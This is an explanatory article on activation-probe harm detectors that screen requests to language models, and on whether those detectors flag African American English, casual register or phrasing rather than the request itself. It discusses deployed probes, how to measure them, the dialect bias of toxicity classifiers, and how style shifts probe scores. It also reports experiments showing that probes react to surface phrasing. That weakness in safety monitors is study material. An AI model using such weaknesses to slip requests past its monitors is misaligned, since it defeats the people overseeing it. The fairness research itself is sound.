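# Do activation-based harm detectors respond to register and dialect rather than intent?

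## What is an activation-based harm detector, and what can it know about intent?

An activation-based harm detector is a small classifier that checks requests to a large language model using the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a request. The detector turns some of these numbers into a single score and flags the request if the score is high enough. Depending on the system, a flag may stop the reply or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. Anthropic and Google both use such detectors, mainly against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

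Earlier filters read text instead of activations. Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, flagged African American English (AAE) as offensive far more often than other English. Guard models, separate language models that label requests safe or unsafe, also read text. A detector that reads activations might avoid this disparity because activations contain more information than a list of words, but it might also inherit it because the model computes activations from those words.

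### From a prompt to a flag

Researchers call this kind of detector an activation probe. They train it on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token, so a 20-token question in a 46-layer model yields 920 vectors. Developers differ on which vectors to keep. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used those from a single layer in the middle of Google's model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the vectors from every layer of Anthropic's Claude and found that using fewer layers made the probe worse.

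Prompts vary in length, so the probe needs a pooling rule that reduces the token vectors to one vector, h. The simplest rule takes the mean over all tokens, and another keeps only the last token's vector. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules and found that those using every token did best, while the last token alone did consistently badly. In a long prompt, though, the dangerous part may be a small fraction of the text, so the mean barely reflects it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) addressed this by scoring each token, smoothing the scores along the text and keeping the highest.

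Once the probe has h, it computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. Many probes then squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector flags the text.

### Where the weights come from

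The mean-difference probe needs almost no training. A researcher runs some harmful and some harmless requests through the model, averages the pooled vectors of each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, scaled to length 1, is w. A new request scores high if its vector lies far in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) built probes this way from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

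Logistic regression learns w and b from the same kind of labeled examples. It adjusts them so that the squeezed score, read as a probability of harm, comes as close as possible to the labels, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. Unlike a difference of averages, it can shrink the weight on numbers that vary a lot but don't help tell the two sets apart.

An attention probe also learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, q and v. For each token vector x, the product v · x gives that token's own score, and exp(q · x), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens, gives its share of the total:

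score = Σ exp(q · x) (v · x) / Σ exp(q · x)

A token with a large q · x can dominate the result while dozens of others hardly matter. Kramár and colleagues used a version that first passes each vector through a small neural network and then adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector called Latent Guard, which compares directions. (A 2024 filter for image generators has the same name.) In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's text and open the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests grouped together at the last token of the user's instruction, even when the model had agreed to answer them, whereas at the last template token, requests grouped by whether the model refused. They therefore read the activations at the end of the instruction,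 hoping to detect harmfulness separately from refusal.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write out the formula:

score = average over layers of [ cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻) ]

Here μ⁺ is the mean vector of the harmful examples at a given layer, and μ⁻ is the mean of the harmless ones. The cosine measures how similar two vectors are in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The original rule flags a request when the score is zero or higher, meaning the request is on average at least as similar to the harmful mean as to the harmless one.

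The original Latent Guard method uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless requests that it answered. The choice of examples therefore depends partly on whether the model refused, even though the detector is meant to measure something other than refusal. Later studies vary the method. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used different examples, averaged over a chosen band of layers, and replaced the cutoff at zero with one calibrated on harmless prompts. Results reported for "Latent Guard" may therefore come from somewhat different detectors.

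### Why developers use probes

The main reason is cost, since a guard model has to process the whole conversation, whereas a probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises running costs by about 25%. For a simple probe, they gave an illustrative figure of 0.1% because the true figure depends on confidential details.

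A probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector needs about 377,000 operations per token, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using six orders of magnitude less compute.

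### Two systems in production

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is generating its reply. When the score passes a threshold, the system runs an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

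Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first generation of these classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to compute.

These figures imply around 110 escalations for every final flag, so most of the probe's false alarms never reach the user as a refusal. A second stage could correct some of the errors that style might cause in the first, but perhaps not all of them, because the probe's score still makes up more than half of the final one. Even with a low overall rate, false flags could be common for particular groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues noted, for example, that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than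 the external classifiers did. In February 2026 Anthropic also introduced probes to detect misuse of Claude for hacking, and the company acknowledged that they would create friction for legitimate security researchers (Fortune, 2026).

Google's researchers designed their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probe they selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average in each window, and keeps the highest average. They also tested a setup in which the probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

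The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless coding prompts and 6.71% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, flagged 14.09% of those cybersecurity questions. Part of the gap between the probe's two rates comes from how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the threshold. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of false alarms on security questions, reasoning that an occasional flag on the latter was acceptable. Setting any threshold involves deciding, explicitly or not, whose harmless requests a system may flag.

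### What the rates measure

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on it, is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

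Take an invented detector with a threshold of 0.45:

| Requests | Scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 4 of 5 |
| Five harmless | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 1 of 5 |
| The same five harmless requests in another style | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 | 2 of 5 |

In the original style, the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove the false alarm but lower the true-positive rate to 60%. The AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, which is 22 of 25, or 0.88.

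If the other style adds 0.1 to every score, the false-positive rate doubles to 40%, while the true-positive rate stays at 80%. The AUROC within that style is still 0.88, because the shift doesn't change how the scores rank. Someone who looked only at AUROC within each style would conclude that the detector works equally well on both.

AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works when false alarms must be rare. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On 647 harmful requests phrased indirectly, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but flagged only 43% of the requests at that threshold.

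The 1% is an average over everyone who wrote the harmless prompts. If one group of speakers wrote 2% of them, the detector could flag 10.8% of that group's prompts and 0.8% of everyone else's, and the overall rate would still be 1%.

### Intent, request and authorization

Developers and researchers often describe these detectors as looking for harmful intent, a word that can cover several things. Schwarz separates them by treating the correct label for a request as depending on its text, the intent behind it, and the context of use, including the writer's role and authorization. A security analyst taking apart a malicious program after a break-in and a criminal adapting it for an attack may use much the same vocabulary. Only the analyst has permission, and the two may also differ in what they ask for and what they privately mean to do with the answer.

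A detector can in principle recover the expressed request, meaning what is asked for in the text, but not private intent that the text leaves out. If a nurse and a poisoner type the same question about a lethal dose into the same model, the model computes the same activations and the probe returns the same score. Even a better probe couldn't tell the two people apart, because its input would be identical in both cases.

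A detector cannot verify authorization for a similar reason. If a user writes "I am a licensed penetration tester", the sentence can affect the detector's output, but the detector cannot check whether it is true. In practice, companies settle authorization outside the prompt. Anthropic's safeguards distinguish between access levels. With Claude Opus 5, it allowed all levels to search for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked the same search in compiled programs. Membership of Project Glasswing, a consortium of public and private organizations, gave access to the more capable Claude Mythos 5, as CyberScoop reported.

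We can fairly expect the score of a detector that reads only the prompt to track, at most, the expressed request. Schwarz labels test requests on this basis, so a request counts as harmful if carrying it out would materially help someone do harm, not merely because it contains alarming words. Even by this standard, probes often perform poorly when harmful and harmless requests share a topic.

Style may also be evidence of intent. If most of the harmful requests in a training set were blunt and slangy, giving slang a higher score might well make the detector more accurate on average, but its false alarms would fall more heavily on people who write the same way and ask for nothing harmful. The argument for scoring dialect this way is weaker, because a person's grammar mostly reflects where and among whom they learned to speak.

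### One question in three styles

Style here covers register, dialect and explicitness. Register is the manner of language a writer chooses for a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a community, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Explicitness, which Karne studied, is how plainly a request states its aim, and it can change while the aim stays the same. The three can vary separately. AAE, for example, has its own formal and casual registers.

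Here is a harmless safety question, made up for illustration, in three versions:

- **Formal Standard American English:** "My neighbor regularly combines bleach with other products when he cleans. With which products should he not combine it?"
- **Casual Standard American English:** "My neighbor's always mixing bleach with other stuff when he cleans. What's he not supposed to mix it with?"
- **Casual AAE:** "My neighbor be mixing bleach with other stuff when he clean. What he not supposed to mix it with?"

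The AAE version follows its own grammatical rules. *Be* marks something habitual, *clean* needs no final *-s*, and the speaker can leave out *is*. All three versions are questions about which mixtures to avoid, and the same answer would serve for each.

A detector that responded to the expressed request would give the formal, casual and AAE versions nearly the same score, and give a higher score to a message asking which mixture would injure the neighbor. If the formal and casual versions scored differently, that would suggest the detector responds to register. A difference between the casual and AAE versions would suggest it responds to dialect, because both make the same request at the same level of formality.

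## What did toxicity classifiers get wrong about dialect?

Toxicity classifiers learned to treat some ordinary features of AAE as signs of abuse. An early example of this mistake involved single words. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labeled toxic or harmless. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

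This could have happened even if the raters had judged every comment correctly, because "gay" would still have been six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to correct the imbalance. This brought the false-positive rates for different identity terms closer together, but adding the same number of random passages did not.

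AAE is harder to search for in a dataset than a word like "gay", because tweets aren't labeled by dialect. Researchers had to infer which tweets were written in AAE.

### How researchers identified AAE

Most of the studies below rely on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets that people in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up what shares of residents in its census block group (typically 600 to 3,000 people) were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets.

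The model learns one vocabulary for each of the four groups, meaning a list of how probable each word is. It treats a tweet as a mixture and assigns every word in it to one of the vocabularies:

P(group k) ∝ P(word | group k) × (n + 10π)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", n is the number of other words in the tweet that the model currently assigns to group k, and π is that group's share of the population where the user tweets. The model repeats this for every word until the assignments settle. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that come from the vocabulary for Black neighborhoods.

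Tweets in the sample averaged about nine words, so the neighborhood has roughly as much weight in this formula as the rest of the tweet. A distinctive word can still outweigh the neighborhood. For example, the spelling *talmbout*, for "talking about", was about 800 times as probable in the vocabulary for Black neighborhoods as in the others. When researchers apply the model to tweets without locations, it uses only the words.

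The model does pick up real features of AAE. Habitual *be*, as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in the tweets of users with high AAE scores as in those of users with high scores for the white vocabulary. (Researchers call the two sets of tweets black-aligned and white-aligned.) But the score mixes dialect with several other things:

- **Place:** a tweet can score high because of where its author lives or because of its words, as Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) noted in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*.
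- **Spelling and topic:** the model sees individual words, not grammar, so it also learns online spellings such as *dwn* for "down" and anything else that one group mentions more often.
- **Swearing:** if people in Black neighborhoods use a swear word more often on Twitter, that word raises the AAE score. A toxicity classifier that reacts to the same word will then appear to react to dialect.

The score also doesn't identify a person's race, since not all African Americans use AAE and some other people do. Blodgett and colleagues themselves called the census figures a "rough proxy". Some researchers count a tweet as AAE at a score of 0.8 and others at 0.9, while *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also assigned tweets to whichever dialect was most probable. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), calls recognizing dialect from writing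 "tricky and contended".

### The gap in false positives

In 2019 two teams used this model to look for bias in hate speech data. Sap, Card and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets. The first, which Davidson and others published in 2017, has about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, by Founta and others, has about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none.

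Tweets with higher AAE scores were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). The correlation was much weaker for the more serious labels. It was 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta data and slightly negative for "hate speech" in the Davidson data.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. These are the false-positive rates for each label, judged against the human raters:

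| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

For the two common labels, the rate was more than five times as high for AAE. This problem didn't show up in overall accuracy, since the Davidson classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Its accuracy on AAE was presumably higher because most AAE tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", so a classifier that leaned towards that label was usually right.

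The classifiers also made the opposite mistake, passing harmful tweets as harmless, more often for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier assigned the label "none" to 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that raters had called abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets. We would expect roughly this pattern if dialect raised or lowered the score, as in the invented example in the previous section, where another style added 0.1 to every score.

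All of these rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If a rater wrongly labeled an AAE tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the tweet counts as correctly classified, so the true gap could be larger than the one in the table.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, so they didn't have to infer dialect. On average, the Davidson classifier gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Nobody had labeled these tweets for offensiveness, so calling the difference a bias means assuming that both groups' tweets were equally offensive on average.

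Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the problem went beyond two datasets. They added three more, by Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, and Golbeck and others. They trained a logistic regression on each of the five, using only words and short phrases as features, then ran each model on 1.1 million black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets.

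In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label to black-aligned tweets significantly more often than to white-aligned ones. The largest gap came from the 2017 Davidson data, where the classifier labeled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets offensive, a ratio of 2.65. Only the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy data showed a significant difference in the other direction, and the classifier rarely applied it to either group. As with the survey tweets, no one had labeled these tweets for abuse, so the ratios compare how often the classifiers flagged each group, not how often they were wrong.

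The pattern also appears outside Twitter and in off-the-shelf classifiers. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, and the open-source Detoxify models on text from YouTube and Twitter and on two collections of spoken interviews. Heavy use of AAE expressions could substantially raise a speaker's toxicity score, even when the speakers were discussing nearly the same subject.

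### How the bias got in

The problem starts with how researchers collect tweets. A random sample would contain little abuse, so most teams search for keywords instead. For the 2017 data, Davidson and his co-authors began with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. Some terms on the list that AAE speakers use were much more common on Twitter than the others, so the sample contained a disproportionate amount of AAE. Because every tweet contained a term from the list, a classifier trained on the sample had few examples of the AAE that people use to talk about everyday topics such as dinner or the bus.

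Raters usually label tweets without knowing who wrote them or to whom. Sap and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could be offensive to someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% among raters shown the dialect and 30.1% among those shown the race. Only the information about race made a significant difference to whether raters said a tweet offended them personally.

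However, besides naming the dialect, the instructions told raters that certain words, and the suffix *-ass*, are harmless in AAE. Some of the drop may come from raters following that advice, or from not wanting to seem prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. The experiment demonstrates that labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, but it can't show which label was right for a given tweet.

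Raters' racist beliefs seem only weakly related to how they rate AAE. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of which were in AAE without any vulgar or anti-Black content. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. They were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

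In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservative raters found AAE posts somewhat more offensive. Some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs, so the result may not be due to dialect alone.

Hiring different raters would probably not be enough to remove the dialect bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled the Waseem data, but the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

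Finally, the classifier learns whatever separates the labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier may learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even when every label is correct. Suppose 80% of the training tweets containing some AAE spelling are abusive. If the classifier finds no other clue in new tweets with that spelling, its best guess for each is "abusive". It will then flag all of them, turning a rate of 80% in the training data into 100% in the output.

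### Is it only the swearing?

The main objection to these findings is that AAE tweets may contain more swear words and reclaimed slurs (slurs now used within the group they once targeted). A classifier that reacted to those words would flag anyone who used them, regardless of dialect.

Davidson and colleagues checked this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. They chose the form of the N-word that ends in *-a*, which African Americans often use innocuously, and "b\*tch". The table gives the rate for black-aligned tweets divided by the rate for white-aligned ones, so 1 means no difference:

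| Training data | Label | All tweets | Tweets with the N-word | Tweets with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta | Abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |

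Most of the gaps shrink and a few reverse, which supports the objection. But some had to shrink, because the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta data labeled about 99% of tweets with the N-word in both groups as hateful, offensive or abusive. The groups could still differ in which of these labels their tweets received, but hardly at all in how often their tweets were flagged.

The two words also can't explain most of the original gap. The Davidson classifier labeled 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets as offensive or hate speech, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The N-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "b\*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged all of these tweets, they would account for only about 3.3 points, or a quarter of the gap. Other swear words could explain much of the rest, and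 so could harmless vocabulary, spelling or grammar.

Sap and colleagues found something similar in the training labels. For each word in the vocabulary, they removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlations between AAE and the labels. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the correlation with the "hateful" label in the Founta data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the N-word. Because they removed only one word at a time, the test doesn't rule out the combined effect of many swear words.

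Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swearing more directly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta data using BERT, a language model that interprets each word in context. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the N-word. The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. With the Founta classifier, the share labeled abusive fell from 68% to 51%, and the share labeled hateful fell from 28% to 5%.

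Swearing has a large effect, but even after the replacements the Davidson classifier labeled 64% of these tweets offensive, compared with 28% in the full set of 50,000 AAE tweets. It's unclear what caused the remaining flags. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They confirmed that replacing swear words lowers the rates but found the results very sensitive to the choice of replacements.

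Harris and colleagues also concluded that grammar made little difference. They searched for phrases from four categories of AAE grammar, such as "he be" and "ain't nobody", and found that the Davidson classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the matching tweets offensive, about the same as for AAE tweets in general. But all these tweets had an AAE score of at least 0.9. The result suggests that AAE tweets with these phrases are labeled offensive no more often than other AAE tweets, but Harris and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't directly compared them with Standard American English. One category also had only 138 tweets, and the list of phrases included some with slurs, as well as "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in casual English generally.

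Swearing and dialect are also hard to separate, because some uses of swear words are part of AAE. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" means "him". In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave that sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Replacing "ass" in such a sentence removes a feature of the dialect along with the swear word, so a study that controls for all profanity may underestimate the effect of dialect.

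Hate speech detectors seem to have more trouble with reclaimed slurs than with swearing in general. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss results from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. Four systems, two of them commercial, almost always classified ordinary swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", as not hateful, but they were only about 18% to 40% accurate on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

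Whether a flag for swearing is an error depends on the classifier's purpose. A website for children might want to block all profanity, whoever uses it, and the Davidson data's "offensive" label covers much ordinary swearing. But the false-positive rates in the first table are calculated only from tweets that human raters had not called offensive. Flagging 46% of those in AAE and 9% of the white-aligned ones is therefore a failure even by the raters' standard, whichever words triggered the flags.

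Swearing and slurs therefore explain a substantial part of the bias in these text classifiers. The evidence does not show whether AAE grammar alone, as in the previous section's question about bleach, would raise a score.

### Which of these problems could affect activation probes?

Switching from text to activations does not fix a skewed sample or a mislabeled tweet, because developers collect and label examples before training the classifier. But developers of activation probes use different data. They need harmful and harmless requests rather than abusive and friendly tweets, and a rater deciding whether a message asks for help making a weapon has less reason to care about a reclaimed slur. The sample could still be skewed if the harmful requests came from one kind of source and the harmless ones from another, since the two sets might then differ in style as well as in what they ask for.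 Labels, including those written by language models, could also be skewed.

To learn an association between dialect and the label, a classifier needs only an input that carries some trace of dialect and training data in which that trace correlates with the label. The input does not have to be text.

How well a classifier can tell different uses of a word apart depends on its input. The logistic regressions that Davidson and colleagues trained gave a word much the same weight wherever it appeared, except when it was part of a short phrase they could recognize. Activations reflect context, so a probe could in principle distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same word used between friends.

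The BERT classifiers give some reason for caution because their final step, like a probe, works on a model's activations. Unlike training a probe, though, training these classifiers normally adjusts the rest of the model too. One tweet in Harris and colleagues' study was about a friend who tells "all ya business" to "ya" partner, and it used the N-word as an ordinary word for the man. The Davidson classifier labeled it hate speech. When "man" replaced the N-word, the classifier labeled the tweet "offensive", although it then contained no swear words.

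## How could style enter a probe's score?

A style can raise a probe's score if it changes the model's activations and the probe gives weight to that change. If a style is more common in the harmful training examples than in the harmless ones, the probe will learn to associate it with harm. Even if the training data is perfectly balanced, the model could represent a style partly in the same way as harmful content, and a probe that detects the content will then respond to the style too.

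### Imbalance and overlap

The arithmetic of the mean-difference probe separates these two effects. Assume that writing a prompt in a certain style adds the same vector d to its pooled activations, whatever the prompt asks for. The style occurs in a share p_h of the harmful training prompts and a share p_b of the harmless ones. The harmful average then contains p_h times d, and the harmless average contains p_b times d. Subtracting one from the other gives

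w = w_content + (p_h − p_b) d

where w_content is the difference the probe would have found if no prompt had the style. Adding the style to a new prompt changes its score by

w · d = w_content · d + (p_h − p_b) |d|²

where |d| is the length of d. The term with p_h − p_b comes from imbalance in the training data, and it disappears when the style is equally common in both sets. The term w_content · d measures the overlap between style and harmful content inside the model. It is zero only if the two directions are at right angles, and balancing the data doesn't change it.

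In an invented example, activation vectors vary randomly with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. The harmful and harmless averages are 4 units apart, and d has a length of 2. The probe's threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts without the style, so it is 2.33 units above their average score.

Suppose first that the style occurs in 30% of the harmful training prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, and that d is at right angles to w_content. Then w extends 4 units in the content direction and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 units in the style direction, for a length of about 4.03. The style raises the score by 0.25 × 2² = 1, or about 0.25 after scaling w to length 1. A harmless prompt in this style needs only 2.08 units of random variation to cross the threshold, which happens about 1.9% of the time.

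Now suppose the data is balanced but the cosine between d and w_content is 0.3. The style moves the score by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units, and the false-positive rate for styled prompts rises to about 4.2%. The table adds some other combinations:

| Training data | Cosine of d with content | Shift in score | False-positive rate with the style | True-positive rate with the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 95% |
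| 30% against 5% | 0 | +0.25 | 1.9% | 97% |
| Balanced | 0.3 | +0.60 | 4.2% | 99% |
| 30% against 5% | 0.3 | +0.81 | 6.5% | 99% |
| Balanced | −0.3 | −0.60 | 0.2% | 86% |

A shift of 0.6 quadruples the false alarms, even though it is small compared with the gap of 4 between harmful and harmless prompts. This happens because few harmless prompts score near the threshold, and a small shift brings many more of them over it. Imbalance can also raise the rate well above 1.9%. If every harmful training prompt had the style and no harmless one did, the rate would be 7.6% even without any overlap. Doubling d's length to 4 would raise the 1.9% to 8.7%, because the imbalance term depends on the square of that length.

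Other probes follow this arithmetic only roughly. Logistic regression may remove part of the overlap, because it can shrink the weight on uninformative variation. Fisher's linear discriminant, which makes this correction explicitly, would lower the 4.2% rate to about 2.2% if half the prompts in each training set had the style, but only to about 3.5% if 5% had it. Attention probes and probes that keep the highest-scoring window are harder to predict, since a style could also change which tokens count toward the score.

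### Do harmful and harmless training prompts differ in form?

In published experiments, the harmful and harmless prompts often differ in style because they come from different sources. Researchers often take the harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful commands, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Schwarz trained probes on this pair. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), which trains models to refuse harmful requests, also used both collections.

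Training a text-only baseline can show how much the harmful and harmless sets differ on the surface. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It distinguished several harmful collections from harmless ones with 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Activation probes trained and tested on the same prompts were more than 98% accurate.

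Schwarz found a similar pattern with AdvBench and Alpaca. Baselines that used only words or short character sequences reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on a broad test, compared with at least 0.996 for the activation probes. But these baselines can use words such as "bomb", which are part of a request's content. The results show that a probe could score well using vocabulary and phrasing, but they don't show that the activation probes did so.

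Wang and colleagues tested the effect of form more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of two collections, and probes trained with Alpaca flagged at most 17% of the reworded prompts.

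This is good evidence that phrasing affects probes trained on such data. However, the instructions asked for similar-sounding words, and some of the replacements are odd English, so the probes may have reacted partly to those word choices. The experiment also varied the phrasing typical of a benchmark, not register or dialect.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) and other studies discussed below suggest that dialect has its own direction in activations. If a training set contains almost no AAE, p_h and p_b are both close to zero for AAE, and its imbalance term vanishes. AAE could still raise the score indirectly if the harmful prompts are more casual than the harmless ones. The probe would then give weight to casual register, and it would also react to AAE if AAE changes the activations in a partly similar direction.

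Work on steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations, provides direct evidence that imbalanced data can affect a mean-based direction. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts using examples that were about 90% from a single group of topics. One mean-based vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the two were closely aligned. Its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced data, and removing the topic direction restored the score. The confound was topic rather than style, and the target was not harm, but a mean-difference probe is calculated in a similar way.

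Trained classifiers have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the target concept. None of this shows what the probes at Anthropic or Google have learned, because they target narrower kinds of harm and were trained on different data.

### What happens when language models write the labels?

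Imbalance can also come from labels, which developers now often get from language models instead of human raters. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in two versions with the same content, one in Standard American English and one with AAE features such as habitual *be* and *ain't*, and asked the models to answer yes or no to whether each message was toxic and whether it expressed anger.

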